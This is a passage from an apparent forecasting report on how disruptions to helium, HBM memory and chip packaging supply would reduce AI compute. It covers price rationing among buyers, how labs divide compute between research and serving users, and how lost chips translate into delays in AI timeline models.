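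The rule for buffer stocks gives a rough estimate of how much Qatari helium the fabs must have replaced. If Korea's "through June" meant 17 weeks with no Qatari helium and normal deliveries from everyone else, a 65 percent loss implies a stock of about 11 weeks of normal use, ignoring boil-off. To reach the end of September, 30 weeks into the war, without losing output, the fabs needed another 8.5 weeks' worth, or about 44 percent of what Qatar would have sent. If the June date assumed no deliveries from anyone, the stock was 17 weeks and the fabs needed to replace only about 13 percent.

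Other materials were exposed too. Korea's central bank was concerned about the industry's dependence on Middle Eastern bromine, and the Seoul government put 14 chip materials on a watch list. Neither warning includes an estimate of how long stocks would last, so they are not enough to support a separate scenario.

### How far the result carries over

Record revenue does not rule out a small loss of output at SK Hynix or Samsung, because both were already running at full capacity and most of the revenue growth came from higher prices. For illustration, if Korean HBM output had been 2 percent below its potential for half a year, the world would have lost 0.8 percent of a year's accelerators, and outsiders would not have noticed.

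Unusually large profits also protected the companies. SK Hynix's operating margin was 72 percent in the first quarter and 80 percent in the third (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Helium is cheap enough that memory makers could probably have paid for it even in 2023, when they lost money, but suppliers and governments might have given them a lower priority then.

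In *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing*, S&P Global expected that a long shortage would mainly cause scarce capacity to shift gradually to the most profitable chips. That would protect accelerators at the expense of others, such as car chips, so forecasts of total chip output should include a larger loss than forecasts of AI compute.

A longer or wider war could still do more damage. The Texas cavern opened only in July 2025, so it may have been far from full when the war began. *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US* (Yu, 2026) describes how Asian fabs have replaced much of their dependence on Qatar with dependence on the United States. A fire at a large American plant, or a US export ban like China's, would now hurt them more than it would have in 2025.

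Epoch AI's forecast about fabs has held up, but one success is only modest evidence for its reasoning. If one forecaster had given a 5 percent chance of serious fab losses and another 50 percent, nine months without any would favour the first by about two to one. Under Laplace's rule of succession, adding 2026 to the five earlier materials scares lowers the probability of a serious loss in the next one from 14 percent to 12.5 percent. For a closure like this one, a reasonable central estimate is that no accelerators are lost. Most of the remaining risk comes from a simultaneous cut to American helium or an actual power shortage in Taiwan or South Korea.

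## Allowing for price: who goes without when chips are scarce

Chip factories kept running through the Hormuz closure partly because other users made do with less helium. Price rationing can protect AI companies in the same way when any other input is scarce. Forecasters who leave this out will often overestimate how much compute AI loses in a disruption, and will overestimate the loss to the largest training runs even more.

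### The 1 − s threshold

Suppose AI companies use a share s of an input and outbid every other buyer, who together use the remaining 1 − s. If a disruption removes a fraction c of the supply, the other buyers absorb all of it as long as c is no more than 1 − s. Beyond that point they have nothing left to give up, and AI's own supply falls by

AI's loss = (c − (1 − s)) ÷ s

Real buyers rarely give up everything. Hospitals keep some helium, and people still buy some phones. If the other buyers will give up a fraction k of their normal use, the threshold falls to k × (1 − s) and the loss becomes (c − k × (1 − s)) ÷ s. The table applies both versions to three inputs, with k set to 0.5, an arbitrary middle value.

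| Input and main buyers | Share s | Threshold if others give up everything | Threshold if others give up half | Loss from a 20% cut, in the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium, all chipmakers | 24% | 76% | 38% | None; none |
| 3 nm logic, Nvidia in 2027 | 70% | 30% | 15% | None; 7% |
| HBM, four largest designers in 2025 | 90% | 10% | 5% | 11%; 17% |

The 3-nanometre share is a rough figure that Dwarkesh Patel recalled from SemiAnalysis's estimates, and it includes the ordinary processors and networking chips that Nvidia makes on that process. It still suggests that other customers are becoming less able to absorb a cut in logic supply. In 2025 they could have absorbed almost any cut, because the four largest designers used only about a tenth of all advanced logic.

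The HBM row is different because most of the remaining 10 percent probably goes to other makers of AI chips, including Chinese ones. If Nvidia outbids them, it makes more accelerators and they make fewer, but the world total does not rise. The losses in the Korean memory scenarios therefore need no correction for AI as a whole, although the four large designers might lose less than their rivals.

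### Why AI companies can pay more

Epoch AI gives the example of a GPU that Nvidia sells for $40,000. At a gross margin of 75 percent, Nvidia keeps $30,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000. If the suppliers have an operating margin of 50 percent, the chip costs them about $5,000 to make. Prices for materials, power or packaging could therefore rise several times over before any company in the supply chain lost money on the chip.

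Memory is the expensive part, so it is a harder test. At the 2026 average of about $1.74 per gigabit, the 288 gigabytes of HBM in a B300 cost around $4,000. If the memory price quadrupled, the HBM would cost about $16,000, and on the figures above Nvidia would still keep about $18,000 per chip without raising the chip's price.

HBM buyers might have to pay that much. Commodity DRAM sold for slightly more per gigabit than HBM in the third quarter of 2026 and fits far more bits on a wafer, so an HBM wafer earned less than a third as much as an ordinary one. Analysts had expected the opposite in January, when *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) described HBM's higher margins as the reason memory makers were moving production lines to it. After an accident at a Korean plant, other memory makers would have little reason to switch wafers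 to HBM until its price rose three- or fourfold, which Nvidia could afford.

Cloud companies, which buy accelerators and rent them out, can also afford to pay more for them. Dylan Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and says some AI labs signed two- to three-year deals in early 2026 at up to $2.40. At $2.40, the margin is about 42 percent on a chip that was already a few years old.

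The AI labs at the end of the chain have thinner margins. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). A year earlier, its compute cost twice its revenue. Its adjusted operating margin reached 11 percent in the third quarter, and it had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). OpenAI lost $20.9 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion (Zitron, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*).

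Labs can outbid other users largely because investors fund them. If that funding ended, the 1 − s rule would protect AI less, but the shortage would also ease because labs would order fewer chips.

### What phone buyers gave up in 2026

The memory shortage of 2026 showed how much of a scarce input other users will give up as its price rises. By October, phone makers' memory costs had risen about 350 percent in a year, according to *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), from the market research firm IDC. IDC counted 255 million phones shipped in the third quarter, 22 percent fewer than a year before and the largest fall it has recorded. Counterpoint estimated a 20 percent fall, which made the quarter the weakest third quarter since 2012 (Rojas, 2026, *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*).

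IDC's latest forecast is that smartphone shipments will fall 14 percent in 2026 and another 12.6 percent in 2027, to 953 million (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). In August, IDC had expected a fall of 16.7 percent in 2026. Phones have also become much more expensive. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast that the average price would rise 27.6 percent in 2026, to $581, and the December forecast puts it at $682 in 2027. PC prices have risen too, and the outlook for PCs in 2027 is also poor.

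Much of the memory went to data centres instead. SK Hynix's record third quarter came mainly from a sharp rise in sales of DDR5 for servers, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). The world's DRAM output, measured in bits, grew only about 4 percent over the year. If phones had used a quarter of the previous year's output (an assumption) and the memory in each phone stayed the same, a 22 percent fall in phone shipments would have freed another 5.5 percent of that output. By this rough calculation, other users, mainly data centres, would have gained memory equal to almost a tenth of the previous year's total.

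This suggests that k in the formula is closer to 0.2 than to 1 within a year, since memory costs had to rise 4.5 times to cut phone shipments by about a fifth. The true k is probably somewhat higher, because phone makers may also have put less memory in each phone.

Suppose data centres use half of all DRAM and k is 0.2. The threshold is then 10 percent, compared with 50 percent under the simple rule, and a 20 percent cut would reduce data centres' supply by the same proportion as everyone else's. In a new shock in 2027, k could be lower still, because phone makers would already have made their easiest savings.

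The loss fell unevenly on phone buyers. Only Apple and Samsung gained market share, while Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo shipped far fewer phones. IDC attributes this to Chinese brands selling more cheap phones, on which they must choose between protecting their margins and their sales.

### Applying the threshold among AI companies

Large labs can outbid other users of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the frontier teams at Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent. The rest went to other language models, image and video generation, recommendation systems such as Instagram's, and scientific work.

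These are shares of installed compute, but a supply shock removes new chips, and the two leading labs take a larger share of those. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two labs start with 20 percent of installed compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples. The table shows what this implies for new chips.

| Year of the illustration | Two labs' share of installed compute at the start | Two labs' share of that year's new chips | Threshold for new chips |
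|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 27% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 36% | 53% | 47% |

If money alone decided who got chips, the two labs could still buy everything they had planned to, even after a three-month halt of all Korean HBM production, which removes about 20 percent of a year's accelerators. But the largest supply cut they could withstand this way falls quickly, and after a few more years at these growth rates they would have few other buyers left to outbid.

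The two labs did outbid other customers in 2026. GPU rental prices rose about 30 percent, and Epoch AI thinks the two labs are the most likely cause. Dylan Patel says that when other customers' one- or two-year contracts for H100s ran out, the labs could take over the chips by offering more. Anthropic also agreed to pay a rival lab, xAI, up to $15 billion a year to rent part of its Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has about as much compute as 300,000 H100s.

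### How labs divide their compute

A lab uses compute mainly to run experiments, to do the final training run that produces each released model, and to serve users (inference). Company accounts usually combine the first two as research and development (R&D).

| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving users | Serving as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.8bn | 26% |
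| OpenAI, 2025 (payments to Microsoft only) | $10.6bn | $6.0bn | 36% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 40% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142m | $38m | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183m | $9m | 5% |

Epoch AI compiled the 2024 serving costs of OpenAI and Anthropic from press reports. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese labs, come from documents they published before listing their shares. The 2025 figures for OpenAI come from audited accounts that Zitron obtained. They leave out what OpenAI paid cloud companies other than Microsoft, and Zitron only infers that the R&D payments to Microsoft were mostly for training.

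Other estimates for OpenAI vary widely. Sacra, a private-company research firm, puts the cost of serving users at $8.4 billion in 2025, about half of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute. It projects $14.1 billion for 2026, which would be 28 percent of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spend on compute this year. A forecaster should probably allow for serving users to take anywhere from a quarter to half of compute spending.

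Final training runs use a small part of R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. They divided the number of calculations each released model needed by the number a GPU performs in an hour, multiplied the result by an hourly rental price of $1.50 to $3.00, and compared this cost with the R&D spending each company reported.

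The rest of the R&D compute went to experiments at different scales, synthetic training data and unreleased models. The estimates are uncertain. For example, excluding video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 percent, and the OpenAI estimate is two years old.

### A lab that loses a fifth of its new chips

This illustrative lab starts the year with 2 gigawatts of chips and plans to add 4, roughly what outside forecasters expected of OpenAI in 2026. It plans to use 35 percent of its compute to serve users. Of the rest, it uses a tenth for final training runs and nine-tenths for experiments and other research. A disruption then removes 20 percent of its new chips, so it ends the year with 5.2 gigawatts instead of 6, a shortfall of 13 percent.

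| Use, in gigawatts | Plan | Cut only experiments | Cut only serving | Cut everything equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Experiments and other research | 3.5 | 2.7 (−23%) | 3.5 | 3.03 |
| Serving users | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 (−38%) | 1.82 |
| Total | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The lab can protect its final training runs completely. These runs happen in bursts, so they need more chips at one time than the yearly average. If the lab did all of its final training in a single three-month run, it would need about 1.6 gigawatts during those months, which fits easily within 5.2 gigawatts. The main difficulty would be location, because a large run needs chips connected by fast links. If the missing chips were meant for the site where the lab planned its next run, the lab would have to move users and experiments off another large site.

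The lab would first try to rent the missing 0.8 gigawatts. At Dylan Patel's estimate of roughly $10 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost about $8 billion a year, if any capacity were available. The lab would then probably limit free users, raise prices for its heaviest customers and drop its least promising experiments. Patel expected labs to turn away demand and raise their margins in 2026 even without a disruption, because they had too little compute.

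Better software and hardware could hide part of the loss from users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much work. At that rate, three months of improvement would offset a 13 percent cut. But the lab has presumably already planned for those improvements, some of which may depend on the new chips that the disruption delayed.

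### Contracts also decide who gets chips

The threshold assumes that scarce parts go to the highest bidder, but much of the supply is already under contract. SK Hynix's long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. They typically run for five years and set prices within a range agreed with each customer, so a newcomer can't get that memory just by offering more. The Korea Daily's *Memory Semiconductor Shortage* (2026) relays a story that Elon Musk offered Samsung's chairman a long-term contract and then help with financing a new plant. The chairman asked both times what else Musk could offer, because other companies were proposing the same.

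Google had a similar problem with TSMC, according to Dylan Patel. Nvidia had ordered early and promised not to cancel. When Google later asked for more wafers for its own accelerators, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps find 5 to 10 percent more for 2026. By then Google had sold about a million of its accelerators to Anthropic. Patel also says TSMC would rather allocate wafers to Amazon's ordinary processors than to Amazon's AI chips, because it expects steadier demand for the ordinary processors.

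These cases show that offering more money secures supply only slowly. They are much weaker evidence that AI as a whole would lose out, because cloud companies hold many of the contracts, and the largest cloud companies are among the 14 customers with long-term agreements at SK Hynix. Contracts mostly preserve the existing division of supply, which protects the AI companies that signed early and leaves the others exposed to shortages.

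A disruption could still make contracts matter more. A supplier that loses a factory may declare force majeure and cut deliveries to every customer by the same percentage, much as the helium supplier Airgas did. If data centres use half of some input and a disruption removes 10 percent of the supply, data centres that outbid everyone else lose nothing, and the other buyers lose 20 percent of theirs. If the supplier instead shares out the cut in proportion, every buyer loses 10 percent.

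For the first few months after a shock, an equal cut is probably the safer assumption. Over a year, buyers have time to resell, renegotiate and move orders, so the result should come closer to the threshold.

### Users pay for the research

Serving users brings in most of a lab's money, even though it looks like the easiest thing to cut. Epoch AI estimates that from August to December 2025, OpenAI earned about $6 billion and spent $4 billion on compute to serve its users, or $1.50 of revenue for every dollar of that compute. At that ratio and a cost of $10 billion a gigawatt, the lab in the example would save $8 billion a year by cutting 0.8 gigawatts of serving but lose $12 billion of revenue. The $4 billion difference would have paid for another 0.4 gigawatts of research.

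Anthropic's figures suggest that cutting off paying users has since become more expensive. Serving cost about 60 percent of its revenue in 2025. The same percentage in the first half of 2026 would have been $9.8 billion, more than its entire compute bill. If serving took 40 percent of that bill, as it did of the 2025 spending in the table, each dollar of serving compute earned about $4.50. Some of Anthropic's sales run on compute that its cloud partners pay for, which would inflate this ratio, but a lab with even roughly similar numbers would cut experiments before cutting off paying customers.

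Free users bring in little revenue in the short term, so a lab loses little at first by cutting their use. A lab with cash reserves can also accept lower revenue for a few quarters. Price rises drive away the least valuable uses first, so revenue should fall by less than compute. A forecaster could reasonably assume that a lab cuts free use and some low-paying use in a short disruption, and shifts most of the lost compute to research if the disruption lasts.

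### Experiments and the largest training run

If labs respond to a chip shortage mainly by cutting experiments, protecting the final training run may not protect progress. Labs use experiments to learn which ideas work, and the final run combines the results. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, even though its data centres kept growing. Compute evidently did not limit the size of that run, so a lab could keep training larger models on schedule while improving them more slowly.

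This objection is largely right, and it weakens any forecast that tracks only the largest training run. If experiments took the whole cut at the lab in the example, total research compute would be 21 percent below plan, but such a forecast would show no loss.

But progress would probably slow by less than 21 percent, because the lab would drop its least promising experiments first. Denain and Wu also point out that experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs or when a job fails. A lab short of chips would have a strong reason to reduce that waste.

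### Smaller labs and outside researchers

The companies and researchers least able to pay would lose the most. CoreWeave, a large GPU cloud company, rents out more than 98 percent of its compute on contracts longer than three years, according to Patel, and OpenAI has mostly signed five-year contracts. Smaller customers more often rent for six months or a year, so a shortage raises their costs sooner. MiniMax rented all the compute it used for R&D, and Z.ai relied mainly on rented compute.

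A university group with $100,000 could buy 50,000 GPU-hours at $2.00 an hour. After a 30 percent price rise like the one in 2026, the same money would buy about 38,500, or 23 percent fewer. This reduction is as large as the cut to experiments in the example, and it comes from price alone.

Many safety researchers outside the large labs are in the same position, while those inside compete with product and research teams for the lab's chips. Some safety work needs only small models and older GPUs, so a shortage affects it less. Outside safety researchers and academics use so little compute that their losses would barely change a forecast of total or frontier compute. A forecaster who wants to know whether outside safety research will keep pace with the frontier has to estimate those losses separately.

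## Turning lost chips into delay

In a timeline model, a loss of accelerators delays when installed compute reaches each level. The delay depends on how fast installed compute is growing. If it triples every year, a 10% shortfall takes about five weeks to make up. If it grows by only 10% a year, the same shortfall takes more than a year.

### From lost output to a lag in installed compute

Suppose the world has 10 gigawatts of AI chips, installed compute grows 3.3-fold a year, and nobody retires old chips. A disruption then removes 20 percent of new chips for six months.

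1. Without the disruption, installed compute would reach 18.2 gigawatts after six months, so factories would add 8.2 gigawatts.
2. The disruption removes a fifth of those additions, or 1.6 gigawatts.
3. Installed compute ends the six months at 16.6 gigawatts, 9 percent below plan.
4. On the planned path, it would have passed 16.6 gigawatts 29 days earlier, so it is about a month late.

The general version uses g for the continuous growth rate of installed compute, x for the fraction of new output lost and T for the length of the loss in years. A growth rate of g multiplies the stock by e^g each year, so 3.3-fold growth means g = 1.2. The fraction of installed compute missing at the end is

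L = x × (1 − e^(−gT))

and the delay in years is

delay = −ln(1 − L) ÷ g

The term in brackets is the share of the planned stock that factories would have added during the disruption. The delay is the time a stock growing at rate g takes to make up the missing fraction, L. With x = 0.2, T = 0.5 and g = 1.2, L is 9 percent and the delay is 0.079 years, or 29 days.

A quick upper bound on the delay is x times T, the share of output lost times the length of the disruption. Losing 20 percent of output for six months delays installed compute by at most 20 percent of six months, or about 36 days. The true delay is a little shorter because output grows during the disruption, so factories can make up the missing chips faster at the end than they could have at the start.

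Retiring old chips makes the loss slightly larger because more of the planned stock has to be new. If owners retire a fraction r of their chips each year and planned production would have replaced them, L becomes x × (1 − e^(−(g + r)T)). With r at 0.2, roughly a five-year working life, the delay in the example rises from 29 days to 32.

### After the factories recover

The lag after the disruption depends on how many chips the factories make once it ends. If they return to the output they had planned, the missing 1.6 gigawatts are never made up, but they become a smaller share of the total as it grows. A year later, installed compute is 58.9 gigawatts instead of 60.5, and the lag has shrunk to about eight days. The lag t years after the disruption is −ln(1 − L × e^(−gt)) ÷ g.

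If chip output instead stays in proportion to the smaller stock, installed compute is still 9 percent below plan a year later, at 55 gigawatts, and remains a month behind plan from then on. This could happen if AI companies buy new chips mainly with what they earn from the chips they already have.

The shrinking lag is the better assumption for most accidents at a memory or packaging plant. Output from the undamaged factories and from new lines already under construction doesn't depend on how many accelerators are in use, and customers were queuing for chips in 2026. The lag could fall to zero if the industry stores the unused parts and has enough spare capacity to assemble them later.

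A halt in ASML's deliveries is different because it removes factory capacity. In the earlier example of a six-month halt, AI chip output falls 6 gigawatts a year short of plan, so installed compute is 6 gigawatts short after one year and 12 after two. The gap keeps widening until ASML catches up.

### The latest growth rate

The value g = 1.2 comes from an older Epoch AI estimate that the total capacity of all AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More recently, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which makes g about 0.92. Epoch AI estimates that growth was roughly sixfold in 2023 and sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024. Those signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, because the data end before Nvidia booked any Rubin sales.

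The older estimate measures the stock and the newer one measures new chips, and these grow at the same rate only in a steady expansion. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the stock tripled while the year's additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. When additions grow more slowly than the stock, the stock's growth rate gradually falls towards theirs, so 2.5-fold is the better guide for a shock in 2027 or later. A forecaster with a plan for each quarter doesn't need to choose g for the first formula. L is then x times the planned additions during the shock, divided by the planned stock when the shock ends.

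The table repeats the example with each growth rate, assuming output returns to its planned path. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone.

| Growth of compute | g | Installed compute below plan | Lag at the end | Lag a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 1.2 | 9.0% | 29 days | 8 days |
| 2.5-fold a year | 0.92 | 7.4% | 30 days | 12 days |
| 4-fold a year (OpenAI) | 1.39 | 10.0% | 28 days | 7 days |

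The choice of g hardly changes the lag at the end of the disruption, because faster growth makes the loss larger but also quicker to recover. It matters more for a milestone due a year or more later.

With g at 0.92, the earlier illustrative scenarios translate into these delays:

| Disruption | x | T | Lag at the end | Lag a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike cuts one Korean firm's HBM by 10% | 4% | 2 weeks | Half a day | Under a day |
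| TSMC site with a quarter of its CoWoS capacity closes, all other lines full | 25% | 2 months | 14 days | 6 days |
| One Korean firm loses half its HBM lines | 20% | 3 months | 17 days | 7 days |
| All Korean HBM production stops | 80% | 3 months | 71 days | 27 days |
| Korean HBM exports stop | 75% | 1 year | 8 months | 79 days |

These lags start when accelerator shipments fall, which is at least 8 weeks after most of the events. They apply only if data centres had power ready for the missing chips.

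### How timeline models use compute

Most timeline models multiply the compute used for training by a measure of software efficiency to get effective compute. An AI system trained with twice the chips, or with algorithms that need half as many, has twice the effective compute. The timeline models differ in how they forecast the number of chips and how they connect effective compute to what AI can do.

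The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario's compute forecast had the world's AI compute growing smoothly, by about 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with leading companies holding a rising share. So far the total has grown faster, and Epoch AI found that it tripled in 2025.

The AI Futures Project's current model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), starts by extrapolating the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Training compute raises the capability of each new AI system, and experiment compute limits how quickly researchers improve the software. Compute growth can slow in the model as companies reach limits on chip production, investment and energy, but this slowdown is gradual rather than a temporary cut lasting some months.

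In most of the group's simulations, software accounts for most of the progress towards AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. Chips still matter because software research needs them for experiments. Once AI can do all the coding, experiments become the main limit on that research, so a chip shortage then should slow progress more than an equal shortage today.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts by much more than the delays in the tables. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole software staff, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

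Epoch AI's economic model, GATE, estimates how much effective compute AI would need to automate a given share of the world's tasks. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE reaches AGI in 2034 with its median settings. The supply of compute in GATE depends on how much the simulated economy invests, and expanding quickly costs extra. Those costs smooth the growth of compute, so the model has no natural way to represent a sudden loss of memory chips.

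Epoch AI's 2024 report on whether scaling could continue through 2030 came closest to modelling the supply chain. Epoch estimated the largest training run that power, chips, data and communication delays would each allow, and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 calculations was feasible by 2030. It expected packaging and HBM to limit chip production, but still projected enough chips for a larger run than the power supply would allow.

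Later data fit that projection fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4 from mid-2025, used about 5 × 10^26 calculations. Reaching 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2030 would take growth of about threefold a year from there. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year.

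Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth will slow because larger projects take longer to build and investors want to see returns before committing more money. That would lower the growth rate of compute for years, whereas a partial supply shock lowers the amount of compute, mostly for a shorter time.

All four forecasts show chip supply as a smooth path, so a user who wants to include a shock has to lower the curve by hand. For a model that takes installed compute as its input, the user multiplies the planned value by 1 − L × e^(−gt) at each time t after the disruption. For a model that takes new chips as its input, the user cuts the input by x during the disruption and leaves it unchanged afterwards.

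Some forecasting models add up all the compute ever used to train an AI system. A chip shortage doesn't undo finished training, and developers keep the systems they already have, so only the compute they can use from then on should fall.

### When compute growth slows for years

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon of AI agents, a measure used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An agent's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes human experts. The time horizon at 50 percent success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

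Their theory has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Algorithms improve as researchers run experiments, and the experiments need compute too. New ideas also become harder to find over time, so keeping up a constant rate of improvement takes ever more experiment compute. When compute grows steadily, the rate of algorithmic progress settles at a fixed multiple of the rate of compute growth. It follows that

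growth of time horizon = constant × growth of research compute

Halving compute growth would therefore halve the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers' labour contributes to progress and keeps growing as before. In that version, halving compute growth reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

To test part of the theory, they compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms. If the theory is right, every doubling of training compute should lengthen the time horizon by the same percentage. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within groups, and 95 percent after they adjusted for some models having too little training data for their size. At their estimated slope, doubling compute lengthened the horizon by about 37 percent.

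Whitfill and colleagues call this evidence limited because it covers only two model families and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. They also estimated many of the time horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them directly.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, reported in September 2025, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028, and assumes that growth continues at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030. Under these assumptions, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent success, the same milestone comes seven years later than in a simple extrapolation. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

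The delays are longer still if extra compute brings diminishing returns. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay to one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

These delays come from a permanent change in growth, so none of them is an estimate for a factory accident. In a forecast of this kind, the growth rate matters far more than a one-time loss. For example, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time-horizon measure, extrapolates from OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes, to one-month tasks. That takes about eight doublings of 218 days each, or 4.8 years. Making every doubling take 10 percent longer would add almost six months, while shortening the starting horizon by 10 percent would add only 33 days.

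The study also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster without more chips. If one occurred, a compute shortage would delay progress less than Whitfill and colleagues estimate.

### How much of the delay reaches capabilities

The study is still useful for a temporary shock because it gives one end of a range. If capability depends only on compute, as in its main model, a 30-day delay in compute delays capability by 30 days.

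This is also close to the furthest a shock could set back AI developers as a group. If installed compute on every date is at least what the original plan had for 30 days earlier, developers could follow that plan 30 days late, provided their researchers and data are still available.

For the other end of the range, suppose that software improves at its usual pace whatever happens to chips. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, a continuous growth rate of 1.25. Adding the 0.92 growth rate for compute gives 2.17 a year for effective compute. At that rate, making up the 7.4 percent loss in the example would take only 13 days.

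| When the milestone was due | Capability depends on compute alone | Software improves regardless |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the disruption | 30 days | 13 days |
| One year later | 12 days | 5 days |

The lower figures probably fit a short disruption better. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithms respond at once to a change in compute, but they estimate that the adjustment takes months. A three-month shortage would end before the drop in experiments had its full effect. The range is also uncertain, since their 95 percent interval for algorithmic progress runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

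### Why a six-week pause delayed AI by only days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model.

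Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported the AI Futures Project's estimate that this one-company pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thought the true delay was slightly longer. Applying the same ratio to a chip shortage would be a mistake, because a pause by one company leaves most drivers of progress in place.

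Anthropic kept its chips, so it can use them for experiments or for serving customers while the training run waits. Its competitors have carried on as before. When the pause ends, Anthropic can start the run with whatever its researchers learned in the meantime, and perhaps with more chips.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that progress catches up after a limit on training compute only if the limit ends suddenly and developers can return to roughly where they would have been. A company that still owns all its chips is well placed to do that, but an industry that never received its chips lacks the hardware to catch up unless suppliers stored the parts.

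Suppose every accelerator factory in the world closed for six weeks. When they reopened, installed compute would be six weeks behind plan. A year later, with 2.5-fold growth and production back on its old path, it would still be 16 days behind. Using the range above, capabilities would then be delayed by about 7 to 16 days, several times the estimate for Anthropic's pause.

Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial", in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He was comparing the delay with the gap between leading American companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay can erase one company's lead while hardly changing when the first company reaches a dangerous capability.

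In these forecasts, a two-week delay repeated for every model would have more effect than a single two-week pause, because much of the gain comes from each AI system helping to build the next. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new model for research on AI capabilities. Lifland estimates that if the industry did this for every model improvement from now on, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

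### Two common errors in estimating the delay

Some estimates treat lost output as lost installed compute. In the example with g at 0.92, this mistake would take 20 percent off the world's compute instead of 7.4 percent, giving a delay of 89 days instead of the correct 30.

Some forecasters count late chips as lost. Suppose a tenth of a year's accelerators arrive one quarter late, in the following year. At the end of the first year, installed compute is 6 percent below plan, which puts it about 25 days behind schedule. If the factories deliver the late chips on top of everything planned for the next quarter, compute is back on schedule by the end of that quarter. A forecaster who counted those chips as lost would still project compute about ten days behind schedule at the end of the second year.

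Late chips still reduce the compute available, since nobody can recover the calculations they would have done during the missing quarter. They may also displace other chips, as the delayed Rubin racks could in 2027. The simplest way to tell lost chips from late ones is to add up two years of planned output. If the two-year total has fallen, the industry has lost chips, and if only the first year has fallen, most of the missing chips are late.

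## Modelling many small shocks alongside the loss of Taiwan

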